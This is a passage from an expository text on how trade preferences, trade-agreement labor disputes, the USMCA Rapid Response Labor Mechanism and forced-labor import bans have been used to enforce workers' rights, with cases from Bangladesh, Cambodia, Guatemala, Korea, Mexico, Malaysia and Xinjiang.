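Anyone may petition the US government to review a country, and American unions have filed many of the petitions. A committee of officials led by the US Trade Representative decides whether to accept a petition, hears both sides and can keep the review open for years. The president may then withdraw the preference for some or all of the country's products, so importers pay the normal tariff. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, investigates and can withdraw preferences for serious and systematic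 violations of principles in the core ILO conventions or the main UN human rights treaties.

The threat of a 12 percent tariff, which exporters feared as protectionism, also gives the exporting country's government a financial reason to comply. On five million shirts, the tariff would cost $3 million a year, while safe buildings would cost $500,000. A government concerned only with money would concede during the review, before it lost anything. Once the importing country has withdrawn the preference, it can offer only to restore it. In the meantime, the tariff falls on every factory that makes the listed products, including those that had already paid for fire exits.

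### Bangladesh and a program that lapsed

The threat to suspend a trade preference is much weaker if the preference doesn't cover a country's main exports. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, petitioned against Bangladesh in 2007. The review was still open when Rana Plaza collapsed in April 2013, and President Barack Obama suspended the preference two months later. But the American program excludes most clothing, and clothing makes up nearly all of what Bangladesh sells to the United States. The suspension affected about 1 percent or less of those sales.

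Bangladesh amended its labor law that July, and officials began to register more unions. The suspension may have contributed, but the tariffs cost Bangladesh too little to explain the change. The EU, which did admit Bangladeshi clothing duty-free, had far more to withdraw, and it was negotiating its labor compact with Bangladesh at the same time. The American suspension probably mattered most as a sign of what the EU might do next.

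The United States no longer has even this much leverage over most of the countries concerned. Congress let the program expire on 31 December 2020, and importers have paid normal tariffs since then. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *GSP Could Aid China De-Risking Strategy, Lawmakers Say* attributes the deadlock partly to a disagreement over whether to add conditions on human rights and the environment. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *GSP Trade Agreement Bill Passes House Ways & Means Along Party Lines* reports that a House committee approved a renewal bill in 2024, with 25 Republicans in favor and 17 Democrats against, but the bill never became law. Bangladesh had not regained its preference when the program lapsed. Goods from countries with good labor records then faced the same tariffs as goods from Bangladesh, so the program no longer gave any government a reason to improve.

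Africa is the exception because in February 2026 Congress revived the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which has its own eligibility conditions. According to USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer on the Reauthorization*, the act covers over 1,800 products, in addition to more than 5,000 under GSP. Both sets of African preferences run only to the end of 2026. A government that expects its preferences to expire in a few months has little reason to make costly reforms to keep them.

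### Cambodia loses part of its preference

The EU made a larger threat against Cambodia. It lets the poorest countries export everything except arms to it duty-free, and most of what Cambodia sold there was clothing and footwear. In February 2020 the European Commission decided to withdraw this preference for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth roughly €1 billion a year. From that August, importers paid normal tariffs on sugar, travel goods such as suitcases, and some clothing and footwear.

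The Commission objected to Cambodia's restrictions on unions and activists, and also to the Supreme Court's decision in 2017 to dissolve the main opposition party before a national election. During the investigation, the government amended its union law and settled some court cases against union leaders, and the Commission acknowledged this progress. But the ban on the opposition party remained, and Prime Minister Hun Sen said that he would not trade sovereignty for market access. Like the governments of Myanmar and Belarus, he conceded minor points but refused the demand that could have threatened his hold on power.

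EU tariffs on clothing go up to 12 percent. If the whole €1 billion had been clothing taxed at that rate, the duty would have been €120 million a year, or 2.4 percent of Cambodia's sales to the EU. Safe buildings add about the same share to the price in the shirt example, so the duty was enough to matter to a buyer choosing between similar factories, but small for the country as a whole.

Comparing Cambodia's exports before and after August 2020 can't show how much the tariffs reduced trade, because the pandemic had already led brands to cancel orders around the world. A difference-in-differences comparison of Cambodian products that lost the preference with those that kept it would be better, but any switch by factories from taxed to untaxed garments would distort it. The effect on travel goods is even harder to isolate, because Cambodian bags also lost their American preference when that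 program lapsed four months later. None of these trade figures would measure whether unions found it easier to organize. An earlier American scheme had taken the opposite approach, offering Cambodia larger clothing quotas in return for better factory conditions.

The severity of abuses doesn't predict which countries lose their tariff preferences. Myanmar's clothing, for example, still had an EU preference in 2026, despite the army's use of forced labor. The EU considers jobs and diplomacy as well as labor rights when deciding whether to withdraw a preference, and other governments can see that it doesn't always act.

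### Guatemala: an effect on trade, and how to prove one

A trade agreement gives both sides rights, so an accusation has to go before arbitrators. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under CAFTA-DR, its trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, after American and Guatemalan unions filed a complaint in 2008. According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, this was the first labor case that the United States took to dispute settlement under a trade agreement. The two governments agreed on an enforcement plan in 2013, but Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of it, and the case restarted in September 2014. The ruling came in June 2017, nine years after the unions' complaint.

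CAFTA-DR forbade a government to leave its own labor laws unenforced if the failure was "sustained or recurring" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, affecting 74 workers. Most of the orders required employers to rehire people they had fired for union activity. The United States still lost the case because of the requirement that the failure affect trade.

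The panel refused Guatemala's demand for proof that its failures had changed the price or quantity of traded goods. An employer who saves money by breaking the law may keep the savings as profit without changing prices, and exchange rate swings may hide any change that does occur. Rival firms abroad may also cut their own wages and so keep their market share. Trade flows would then look the same even though a race to the bottom had worsened conditions in both countries. The panel also had no power to make companies disclose their accounts.

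The United States argued that any failure to protect union rights necessarily affects competition. The panel rejected that too. It required proof that the failure gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer that exported to other member countries or competed with imports from them. The advantage couldn't be too small, brief or local to matter. Neither the company's size nor whether the government had intended to help it was relevant. The arbitrators could infer the advantage from the circumstances without an exact figure.

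Four of the eight employers were shipping companies, and the panel found no proven advantage for any of them. The table shows what the panel decided about the other four.

| Employer | What the evidence showed | Did it prove a competitive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Avandia (clothing) | It fired nine workers, the whole committee of a new union. Nine months after a court ordered it to take them back, two had returned, to worse jobs. | Yes. The workers had lost all their leaders, and the company had learned that it could ignore the court. |
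| Fribo (clothing) | It fired 15 workers and took them back about three months after the court order, seven of them without back pay. | No. Nobody had described how the delay affected the union. |
| Alianza (clothing) | It fired one worker. The United States said there were 32 more but couldn't prove it. | No. One dismissal was too little to go on. |
| Solesa (rubber) | It never took back two workers. | No. There was too little evidence that the company itself exported to member countries. |

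The United States couldn't win the case on Avandia alone, because a single failure is not "recurring". The panel assumed for the sake of argument that the eight failures together were recurring, but only one had affected trade. The United States could also have won by showing that failures were so frequent and so well known that employers in general expected to go unpunished, but it had no evidence that other employers knew about any of these cases.

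A second claim, about labor inspections, failed for a similar reason. The United States accused the inspectors of neglecting coffee farms and clothing factories. The panel found proof of one failure, in 2007, when the authorities imposed no penalty on Fribo for obstructing an inspection.

*Trade and Labour Linkages and the US-Guatemala Panel Report* calls the panel's reading of "affecting trade" relatively narrow and asks whether it was correct. The panel's reading was far broader than Guatemala's, and a single well-documented case satisfied it. The larger difficulty is getting evidence. Someone has to testify that fear caused a union to fail, and the people who know this best may still work for the company. The test also treats a fired organizer differently depending on what her employer sells. Even a long series of ignored court orders would normally fall outside the agreement if the employer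 were a bakery that serves only its neighborhood.

A win against Guatemala would not have allowed the United States to impose heavy sanctions. CAFTA-DR capped the annual fine in labor cases at about $15 million, and the money would have gone into a fund for improving labor conditions, normally in Guatemala. Partly in response to the loss, American negotiators later included a mechanism for acting against individual factories in their agreement with Mexico and Canada.

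### Korea: a breach with no penalty

In their 2011 agreement, the EU and South Korea each promised to respect the principles of the ILO's fundamental rights in their laws and practices, and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the core conventions. Korea had not ratified four of them: 87 and 98 on unions, and 29 and 105 on forced labor.

The EU was slow to complain. Its official advisory group of unions, businesses and other organizations asked for formal talks in 2014 and again in 2016, but the Commission preferred informal talks. The Commission requested formal consultations in December 2018 and a panel of experts in July 2019.

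Korea argued that the panel had no authority because nobody had shown that the disputed laws affected trade. It doubted, for example, that chauffeurs' difficulties affected trade with Europe. The panel disagreed. According to Peers (2021), a law professor at the University of Essex, it reasoned that the labor chapter covered trade-related matters "except as otherwise provided", and that the commitment to fundamental rights was one of the exceptions. That commitment referred to ending "all" forced labor, and a country can't ratify an ILO convention only for the workers who make exports.

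The panel also rejected Korea's argument that the EU was being protectionist. It cited research that protecting core rights doesn't harm a country's competitiveness. Peers thinks this could cause trouble for the EU later, because if it accuses a partner of failing to enforce its own labor laws, it will have to prove an effect on trade, and the partner can quote the panel in its defense.

On 20 January 2021 the panel found that three of the four disputed rules in Korea's union law broke the agreement. The law did not let dismissed, unemployed or self-employed people join unions, and a group that admitted them could lose its legal status as a union. An employer could therefore put a whole union's status at risk by firing one member. The law also required union officials to be members of the union. The EU lost on the fourth rule, about registering unions, because the evidence was contradictory.

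The EU also lost on ratification. The panel held that the promise to make efforts was legally binding but set no deadline, and that Korea had done enough by sending bills for three conventions to parliament in 2019. Peers points out that other countries can infer from this that a delay of nearly ten years is acceptable.

Korea only had to make its "best efforts" to accommodate the panel's recommendations, and the EU could not impose a fine or a tariff. Even so, Park's *Three 'ILO Ratification Agreements' Finally Passed the National Assembly Threshold* reported that Korea's National Assembly approved Conventions 29, 87 and 98 on 26 February 2021. The government ratified them in April but left out Convention 105, which forbids forced labor as a punishment for political views. Korea's National Security Act allows prison with labor for people who praise North Korea. Nissen adds that the government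 was also worried about conscription, which Convention 29 explicitly permits and Convention 105 doesn't mention.

### What moved the Korean parliament

*The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* describes the ratifications and the changes to Korea's union law as results of the dispute. The dates only partly support this. Parliament amended the union law in December 2020, a month before the panel reported, so the ruling can't have caused the amendment, though earlier stages of the dispute might have. The government announced its ratification bills in May 2019, four months after the first consultations. It had previously insisted that Korean law must change before ratification.

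Ratification was also part of President Moon Jae-in's program. His party lacked the three-fifths majority needed to pass bills over the opposition, and the bills expired when the Assembly's term ended. The party then won about three-fifths of the seats in the April 2020 election. By the end of that year it had passed the union laws over the opposition's objections, according to Asia Economy's *Expert Panel*. The Korean employers' federation had also opposed ratification. The ILO had been criticizing Korea's union rules since 1995, under governments of both parties, and the rules changed when a government that already wanted to change them had enough votes.

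The EU probably influenced when this happened more than whether it did. Asia Economy's *Re-promotion of the Three Labor Laws for Ratification of ILO Core Conventions* says that European pressure was speeding up the legislation. Jeon reports in *Jung Sye-kyun* that Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun told parliament the EU took a very unfavorable view of the delay and might retaliate. The agreement gave the EU no right to retaliate over labor, but the possibility was still a useful argument at home. Korea officially denied that the consultations had caused its progress on ratification, but governments generally avoid appearing to give in to foreign pressure, so it might well have denied this either way.

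Nissen thinks the EU could have asked for more. Before the panel it dropped its complaints about collective bargaining and strikes, saying Korea had made enough progress, although the ILO's committee on union rights still had concerns. It also avoided naming the export industries, even though Samsung and Hyundai sell directly to European consumers and would have had reputations to protect. Nissen suspects the Commission chose easier issues to show its approach worked and then negotiate an investment agreement.

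Korean politics continued to affect the union law after the dispute. In August 2025 parliament changed the law again, by 183 votes to 3, with the main conservative party boycotting the vote, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean National Assembly passes ‘Yellow Envelope’ bill despite business backlash* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *South Korea*, one of the changes allows people who are not employees to join unions, which is close to what the panel had recommended four years earlier. The law took effect in March 2026.

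### Legal wording and the case for sanctions

The EU's agreement with Korea contains a clause on enforcing labor laws that is almost identical to the one in CAFTA-DR, including the words about affecting trade. The EU could easily have faced the same problem as the United States did in its case against Guatemala, but it relied on the agreement's commitment to fundamental rights instead. The United States could not do the same because CAFTA-DR allowed arbitration only over the enforcement clause.

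*The Panel Report Under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices* (2021) urged Americans to pay attention to the ruling, since US agreements also refer to the ILO's 1998 declaration. But the ruling is less useful to them than this suggests, because the US agreement with Korea allows trade sanctions over labor only for violations that affect trade or investment, and it contains no promise to seek ratification.

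Guatemala faced a possible fine and changed little, while Korea faced none and changed its law. This does not show that governments respond better without sanctions, because the two were asked for different things. To change its law, Korea's government needed a majority in parliament. Guatemala already had laws against firing union members, and courts that ordered employers to take them back. It needed judges and inspectors to enforce those orders against one employer after another, for years. A fine paid by the national government gives judges and inspectors little reason to do so, and costs an employer such as Avandia nothing.

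European unions concluded from the Korean case that the EU needed trade sanctions for labor violations. In *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*, ETUC complained that Korea had made little progress in the decade since signing. The Commission praised the ruling as a success for cooperation, but in June 2022 it changed its policy to seek trade sanctions in new agreements, as a last resort for serious breaches of core labor principles. The EU's agreement with New Zealand was the first to include them.

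## Factory cases under the USMCA

On 1 July 2020 the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced NAFTA with the USMCA. Unlike the trade agreement that covers Guatemala, the USMCA includes a procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, that can penalize the goods of a single factory. The mechanism protects only the right to form unions and bargain collectively.

### The unions it was meant to replace

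The Mexican state tightly controlled unions for most of a century. According to a 2026 Brookings Institution chapter on the mechanism, undemocratic unions signed contracts that protected employers from labor unrest but didn't improve conditions. Critics call these protection contracts.

A 2019 law gave Mexican workers the right to choose their union and to vote on their contract by secret ballot. It also created new labor courts and a federal agency to register unions. Workers could approve or reject their existing contract in a "legitimation vote". Unions that expected to lose had a reason to cheat, and many of the first cases under the USMCA's labor mechanism were about these votes.

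The USMCA was only one cause of the reform. Unions had complained to the ILO about Mexico in 2009, and the Obama administration pressed for changes during other trade talks in 2015 and 2016. Mexico then amended its constitution before negotiators had finished the USMCA. The agreement committed Mexico to completing the reform and gave the United States a way to enforce it.

### From petition to penalty

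The table follows a case through the steps described by Brookings and by the treaty text that Global Affairs Canada, Canada's foreign ministry, publishes.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Any person or group asks a committee of US officials to act. The committee looks for credible evidence that a factory is denying workers their rights. | 30 days |
| Request to Mexico | The United States asks Mexico to investigate and may leave the factory's customs accounts open from that day. | 10 days for Mexico to say whether it will investigate |
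| Investigation | Mexico's labor ministry investigates and tries to correct any violation. | 45 days from the request |
| Remedy plan | If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a plan and a completion date. | 10 days |
| Panel | If they disagree, either about the violation or about the remedy, three labor experts decide. | 30 days after visiting the factory, or after the panel forms if there is no visit |
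| Penalty | If the panel finds a violation, the United States may charge the normal tariff or a penalty on the factory's goods. | 5 business days' notice |

If both governments meet the deadlines, they agree on a remedy plan within 85 days of the petition, compared with nine years for the Guatemala ruling.

The mechanism covers manufacturing, services and mining, but not farming. A workplace qualifies if it trades with the other country or competes with that country's goods or services. The United States therefore doesn't have to prove that a violation gave the employer a competitive advantage, as it had to in its case against Guatemala. In ordinary disputes between governments, the USMCA presumes that a labor violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) links this new presumption to the Guatemala ruling.

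The secretariat draws the three panelists by lot, one each from an American list, a Mexican list and a joint list of people from neither country. Mexico can refuse to let them visit the factory, but the panel must take the refusal into account. Penalties must be in proportion to the violation. They can be harsher if a panel has already ruled against the same factory, or against another factory that has the same owner and makes similar goods. After two such rulings, the United States can stop the goods at the border.

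### Why an open customs account hurts

Customs officials set the final duty on goods some time after they enter the United States, in a step called liquidation. Under the mechanism, the United States can suspend liquidation as soon as it sends its request to Mexico. The goods still cross the border and stores can still sell them, but the duty the importer will owe remains uncertain.

Suppose a factory sends $10 million of goods a month to the United States duty-free, and the normal tariff is 5 percent. After six months of suspension, the importer has received $60 million of goods and may have sold them all. If a panel then rules against the factory, US officials can apply duties and penalties to the open accounts, under the law quoted by Congress.wiki. The tariff alone would be $3 million, and the importer could not add it to the price of goods already sold.

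The importer has to set money aside or ask the factory to cover the risk. Either one gives the factory's managers a reason to settle before any ruling against them. The United States can impose this cost with only a good-faith belief that the factory is violating workers' rights. Mexico's main protection is its right to bring a separate case against misuse, which could bar the United States from using the mechanism for two years.

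### Different rules for Mexico and its partners

*The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen 2024) explains that the three countries created the mechanism to deal with labor rights in Mexico, a long-standing problem in North American trade. On paper, most of its rules apply equally to the United States. But Mexico can bring a case against an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects union rights. In 2019, Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee presented this restriction as an important safeguard for American companies.

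An American worker whose employer fires union members must therefore win a case in the United States before Mexico can help, and by then the worker needs less help. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico but not with the United States. Some unions and other groups want to open the mechanism to workers in all three countries and to farm workers. Mexicans who pick crops in the United States would gain from both changes, since many of them have no union.

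### One factory that stayed and one that closed

The General Motors plant at Silao, in central Mexico, had about 6,500 employees. Its workers were due to vote on a contract held by one of the old unions, and the dispute was over whether that vote was fair. The United States asked Mexico to review the case on 12 May 2021, according to the trade association WITA (2023). The two governments settled it without a panel. The workers got a democratic vote and formed an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5 percent raise.

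The Silao case had much in its favor. General Motors sells under its own name in the United States and had a large plant that it couldn't easily move. The remedy was a vote, which the Mexican government could supervise. The raise came from bargaining afterwards, which the mechanism made possible but couldn't guarantee.

At VU Manufacturas, a car parts factory in Piedras Negras on the Texas border, workers also organized an independent union. The United States brought two cases to support them, but the company closed the factory instead of negotiating a contract. It had been facing bankruptcy before the first petition, so the closure doesn't prove that the cases led to the job losses. The closure also shows a limit of the penalty, because tariffs on future exports don't deter an owner who plans to stop exporting. To tell whether this was displacement, we would need to know whether another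 factory took over the orders and under what conditions.

### How many workers gained

The totals come from different dates and count different things.

| Date | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 19 cases in the car industry had led to eight major union contracts, covering 21,348 workers | Brookings |
| 2025 | 38 requests to Mexico and 26 resolutions; nearly 45,000 workers had benefited and received over $6 million in back pay and benefits | USTR |
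| August 2025 | 32 cases concluded; in 11, workers gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both | Brookings |
| Early 2026 | 42 cases | Brookings |

The US Trade Representative's office counts nearly 45,000 workers as having benefited. Spread evenly among them, $6 million would be about $133 each, so much of what the office counts as a benefit must be something other than money, such as a fair union election. An election matters, but it is worth less to a worker than getting a job back. Even if all 45,000 worked in manufacturing, they would be less than 1 percent of Mexico's more than five million manufacturing workers.

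The eight car industry contracts raised pay by an average of 8.5 percent while prices were rising by 5.5 percent a year. If those raises covered a single year, the workers' buying power grew by just under 3 percent.

These records are good evidence that particular factories held elections, rehired people and signed contracts. They can't show what would have happened without the mechanism, since the 2019 law gave all Mexican workers new rights at about the same time. The factories also aren't a fair sample, because unions tend to file petitions where workers have already organized and have a chance of winning.

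The mechanism may also help workers in factories that never face a case, because managers fear one. Brookings gives the example of a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, where an independent union organized successfully without a petition. But that success could have had other causes, and any wider effect has been too small to show up in Mexican wages as a whole. A difference-in-differences study could compare exporters with factories that sell only in Mexico, but Mexico also raised its minimum wage during these years, which probably affected the two groups differently. Comparing exporters that faced cases with exporters that didn't would miss the effect of fearing a case, because that fear would have changed both groups.

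### The cases that went to panels

Few cases have needed a panel. The first concerned the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, owned by Grupo México. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Mexico Will Address Labor Violations at Auto Facility*, Mexico argued that the courts should deal with the case because the conflict had begun in July 2007, long before the USMCA. Kelley Drye's *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024) reports that the panel found that the alleged violations fell outside the mechanism. The panel didn't rule on whether the company had denied the miners their rights.

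The case was also slow. The panel formed on 30 August 2023 and ruled in 2024, although the treaty gives panels roughly three months to rule, even when they visit the workplace.

The United States also requested a panel over the call-center company Atento Servicios in Pachuca, according to USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*. A call center sends no goods through customs, so an open customs account puts no pressure on it. The treaty allows penalties on services only later in the process. USTR's list of cases also includes Camino Rojo, another mine in Zacatecas.

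Most of the concluded cases ended before a panel ruled. Open customs accounts may partly explain this, and the Mexican government's own interest in enforcing its new law may also have contributed.

### Complaints from employers and unions

Employers object that the penalty starts before they can defend themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that nobody has to tell a company about the allegations before the United States suspends liquidation, and that governments rarely involve the company in drafting the remedy plan. It cites Akwel, a car parts maker in Ciudad Juárez. The United States suspended liquidation for the factory's goods in late 2024 but did not announce a remedy plan until 3 February 2026, more than 14 months later. For the factory in the example above, a delay that long would leave about $7 million in doubt.

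Unions also have reason to dislike such delays, because workers wait just as long for a remedy. In a commentary that Brookings published in March 2026, the AFL-CIO praised the mechanism for winning gains at particular factories. But it said some cases had dragged on and the mechanism had not stopped employers from blacklisting union supporters or refusing to bargain in good faith. It also complained that the new Mexican agency can't fine employers and that Mexico had cut the labor courts' budget.

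The AFL-CIO also judges the USMCA by the US trade deficit with Mexico, which grew from $101 billion in 2021 to $171.5 billion in 2024, and by Mexican factory pay, which is still about a tenth of American pay. These are poor tests of the mechanism, because its purpose under the treaty is to restore union rights and explicitly not to restrict trade.

Support for the system has become less certain on both sides of the border. The Solidarity Center, an American organization that supports unions abroad, played an important part in 18 of the first 40 cases. The US Labor Department ended two of its projects in Mexico, together worth $30 million, though it announced $23.4 million for labor law enforcement there in January 2026. Mexico's government has been demanding more evidence and wants the United States to use the mechanism only as a last resort.

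### After the United States declined to renew

The three governments had to decide on 1 July 2026 whether to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The United States refused to renew it in its current form, as USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) announced. The AFL-CIO had opposed an extension without major changes, but the administration's stated reasons were trade deficits and unspecified "shortcomings".

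The agreement remained in force after the refusal. It runs until 1 July 2036, with annual reviews, and its dispute procedures still apply, according to the National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*. A country can leave earlier on six months' notice, but the United States had not given any.

More cases followed in the autumn. IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) reported one in October at a factory that makes textiles for cars. USTR (2026) announced others in November at Madobox, in Michoacán, and at Industrias FG, which makes hydraulic seals in Morelos. On 23 October it declared a case closed at Amphenol, an electronics factory in Nogales that had interfered with a union and fired workers in retaliation. The same day it announced a remedy plan for the Peñasquito mine in Zacatecas.

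The mechanism's force depends on how much a factory would lose without duty-free access. In July 2026 the United States put a 10 percent tariff on Mexican goods over forced labor, but exempted those that meet the USMCA's rules of origin. The exemption makes the agreement more valuable to exporters. Tariffs without such an exemption weaken the mechanism, because a factory that already pays them has less to lose.

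Labor joined the formal agenda of the talks in July, according to ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. In November President Claudia Sheinbaum said she hoped to conclude a tariff deal with the United States in December, The Rio Times' *Mexico Awaits US Tariffs on Excess Capacity* (2026) reported. On 25 November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess factory capacity but postponed a decision on Mexico without setting a date, according to The Rio Times' *US Holds Off on Mexico in New Tariff Plan* (2026).

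## What customs records show about forced-labor import bans

When the United States leaves an importer's customs account open under the USMCA, the goods still enter the country. An import ban stops them at the border, usually after the importer has ordered and paid for them, so the importer bears the loss when a foreign factory uses forced labor. Forced labor leaves no trace that officers could test for in a shirt, unlike the white phosphorus in the matches that governments banned in 1906.

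Suppose an importer orders 100,000 shirts at $5.00 each and saves 25 cents per shirt, or $25,000, by choosing a supplier that uses forced labor. If customs officers stop the shipment, the importer loses half its value, or $250,000. The cheaper supplier is then worth the risk only if officers stop fewer than one such shipment in ten. If the importer can resell the shirts in another country and lose only $50,000, the supplier is worth the risk as long as officers stop fewer than one in two. How well a ban deters importers therefore depends on how often officers find the goods and whether importers can resell them in other countries.

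### Section 307 and its exception

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 forbids importing goods made wholly or partly by convicts, forced laborers or indentured workers. Congress exempted goods that American producers couldn't supply in sufficient quantity, such as coffee, so importers could legally buy the products of forced labor where there was no American industry to protect. The exception covered more goods as manufacturing moved abroad, and customs issued no new detention orders between 2001 and 2015. Congress removed the exception in February 2016, and customs issued new orders within weeks.

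Anyone can send evidence to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the evidence reasonably indicates forced labor, CBP can issue a "withhold release order", which directs officers at every port to hold the goods it names. The importer has three months to prove that the goods were made without forced labor, or can ship them to another country. If CBP later finds probable cause, a higher standard of proof, it publishes a formal finding and can seize the goods. A producer can get an order lifted by showing that it has corrected the abuses. In June 2026, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*, CBP issued new orders against copper products made in Serbia and clothing made in Jordan.

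### Top Glove repays its workers

The Malaysian company Top Glove was the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. Many of its workers were migrants from countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal who had borrowed money to pay recruitment agents. A worker with a large debt can't afford to quit, so the ILO counts debt bondage among the signs of forced labor.

In July 2020 CBP ordered its officers to hold gloves from two Top Glove subsidiaries. The company began repaying recruitment fees the following month. CBP made a formal finding against it in March 2021, which exposed its gloves to seizure, and lifted the ban that September. By then, according to CBP, Top Glove had paid its workers more than $30 million and improved their working and living conditions.

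The ban is the most likely cause of the repayments. Campaigners had publicized the debts well before July 2020, but Top Glove started paying only after it lost access to American buyers. Its rival Hartalega also agreed to repay fees, although CBP never issued an order against it, which suggests that the threat of a ban influenced other companies too. But buyers were pressing the whole industry at the time, so the order against Top Glove may not explain Hartalega's decision.

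Top Glove could also easily afford the repayments. The pandemic had driven up the price of gloves, and the company made a profit of about $1.9 billion in the year to August 2021. The repayments came to less than 2 percent of that. The jeans maker in Dhaka who hoped to earn 26 cents a pair would have had much less money to repay workers. Repaying old fees also doesn't stop an agent in Bangladesh or Nepal from charging the next recruit. To prevent that, the factory has to pay the agent itself and keep checking that nobody has charged the worker as well.

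### The presumption against Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, the government runs programs that move Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities into jobs on farms and in factories. Researchers have found evidence that people who refuse these jobs risk detention. China denies that there is any forced labor. Unlike Top Glove, a factory in Xinjiang can't end the abuse by repaying its workers, because the pressure comes from the state.

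Tracing each shipment to a coerced worker would be close to impossible, so Congress reversed the burden of proof in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which President Joe Biden signed in December 2021 and which took effect the following June. Customs officers must presume that forced labor went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list. The importer must either show that the goods have no connection with the region or the listed companies, or provide "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labor to make them.

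The first route means tracing materials through every stage of production. For a cotton shirt, that can mean producing records from the sewing factory, the fabric mill, the spinner and the gin that cleaned the cotton. In 2024, a shipment of Volkswagen cars was kept out of the United States after the company found a single part from Xinjiang, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn’t Going Away*. The second route is very hard because it requires reliable information from inside Xinjiang.

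By August 2026, US officials had investigated about 44,000 shipments under the act and refused nearly 27,000 of them, or about 61 percent. Most were electronics. These numbers show that the government enforces the law, but a refusal doesn't prove that forced labor went into the goods. It may only mean that the importer couldn't find a supplier's records. The numbers also leave out orders that buyers canceled because they feared a refusal, and goods that entered unnoticed. A fall in refusals could mean that importers had cut their ties with Xinjiang or that they had learned to hide them better.

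### Where the goods went

In the act's first years, most of the detained goods by value came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, whose factories use many Chinese materials. Some of this was ordinary trade that predated the law. But the pattern also shows that inspectors learn little about where a product's materials came from by reading the country on its label, since Xinjiang cotton can be spun into thread in China, made into fabric in Vietnam and sewn into a shirt in another country.

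Laboratory tests provide a separate check on the paperwork, because cotton contains chemical traces of the soil and water where it grew. In 2024 the testing companies Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir published results for 822 cotton products from American and international retailers, and found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19 percent. The sample wasn't random, and both companies sell such tests. The tests also can't show whether coerced workers picked the cotton. Still, a share near 19 percent would mean that buyers who had promised to avoid Xinjiang cotton were still getting a great deal of it.

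Some solar panel manufacturers responded differently. *Over-Exposed*, a 2023 report by Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy, found that several of the largest had set up separate supply chains for the American market. They could sell Americans panels without Xinjiang materials and use those materials in panels for other countries. Each company could then comply fully with American law while the same workers in Xinjiang made the same materials. This kind of displacement changes who buys the goods without moving the factories.

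Canada, one of these other markets, agreed in the USMCA to ban forced-labor goods, but by 2 October 2026 it had held only 53 shipments for inspection and blocked two, one of textiles and one of seafood. Canada's border agency gave these figures to the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times. Canada's economy is much smaller than that of the United States, but not nearly small enough to explain the difference between its two refusals and the 27,000 by the United States.

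Customs data measure only where goods went, but they could show whether Americans bought less from Xinjiang's main industries. A difference-in-differences study could compare American imports of goods that depend heavily on the region, such as cotton clothing, with imports of similar goods that don't. But American tariffs on China and its neighbors, which changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and affected some goods more than others, could distort the comparison. Xinjiang's export figures are a poor guide too, since they include goods from elsewhere in China that are shipped through the region.

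### What outsiders can learn about the workers

In 2020 several large auditing companies said they would no longer inspect factories in Xinjiang, partly because workers there couldn't speak freely. Researchers now rely mainly on government documents, satellite images, company announcements and interviews with people who have left. These sources can show that local officials had quotas for moving people into jobs and how some workers experienced the moves, but not how many people in a particular factory would quit if they could, or whether that number has changed since 2022.

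If a factory in Xinjiang loses its American orders, officials may close the program, send the workers to another employer or find other customers for the factory. Only closing the program would clearly reduce coercion. Zwolinski's argument for leaving sweatshop jobs alone depends on workers having chosen them, so it doesn't apply to workers whom the state has forced into theirs. But the presumption covers everything made in Xinjiang, including goods made by people who chose their jobs freely and may have no better option. Nobody outside China can say how the two groups compare in size.

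### The European ban from December 2027

The European Union adopted its own ban in November 2024, and it will apply from 14 December 2027. It covers any product made with forced labor, whether a company imports it, makes it inside the EU or exports it. A German factory could therefore break the rule too, which makes the ban harder to attack as protectionism.

Under the EU's rules, authorities must establish that forced labor went into a product before they can ban it, and they cannot presume this for a whole region. The European Commission will investigate suspected forced labor outside the EU, and national authorities will investigate cases within it. If a company or a foreign government refuses to cooperate, the authorities can decide on the facts available. This could matter for Xinjiang, because China could otherwise prevent any ruling by keeping investigators out. The authorities can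 order a company to withdraw the product from sale and must lift the ban once the company shows that it has ended the forced labor.

In the shirt example, the importer could risk detention because it could sell the shirts elsewhere. An EU ban would make that much harder, just as each country that joined the match treaty closed another market to poisonous matches. But because the burden of proof differs, a shipment with missing records could be refused in Los Angeles and still enter Rotterdam, so exporters would have a strong reason to send doubtful goods there.

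### Tariffs on countries without a ban

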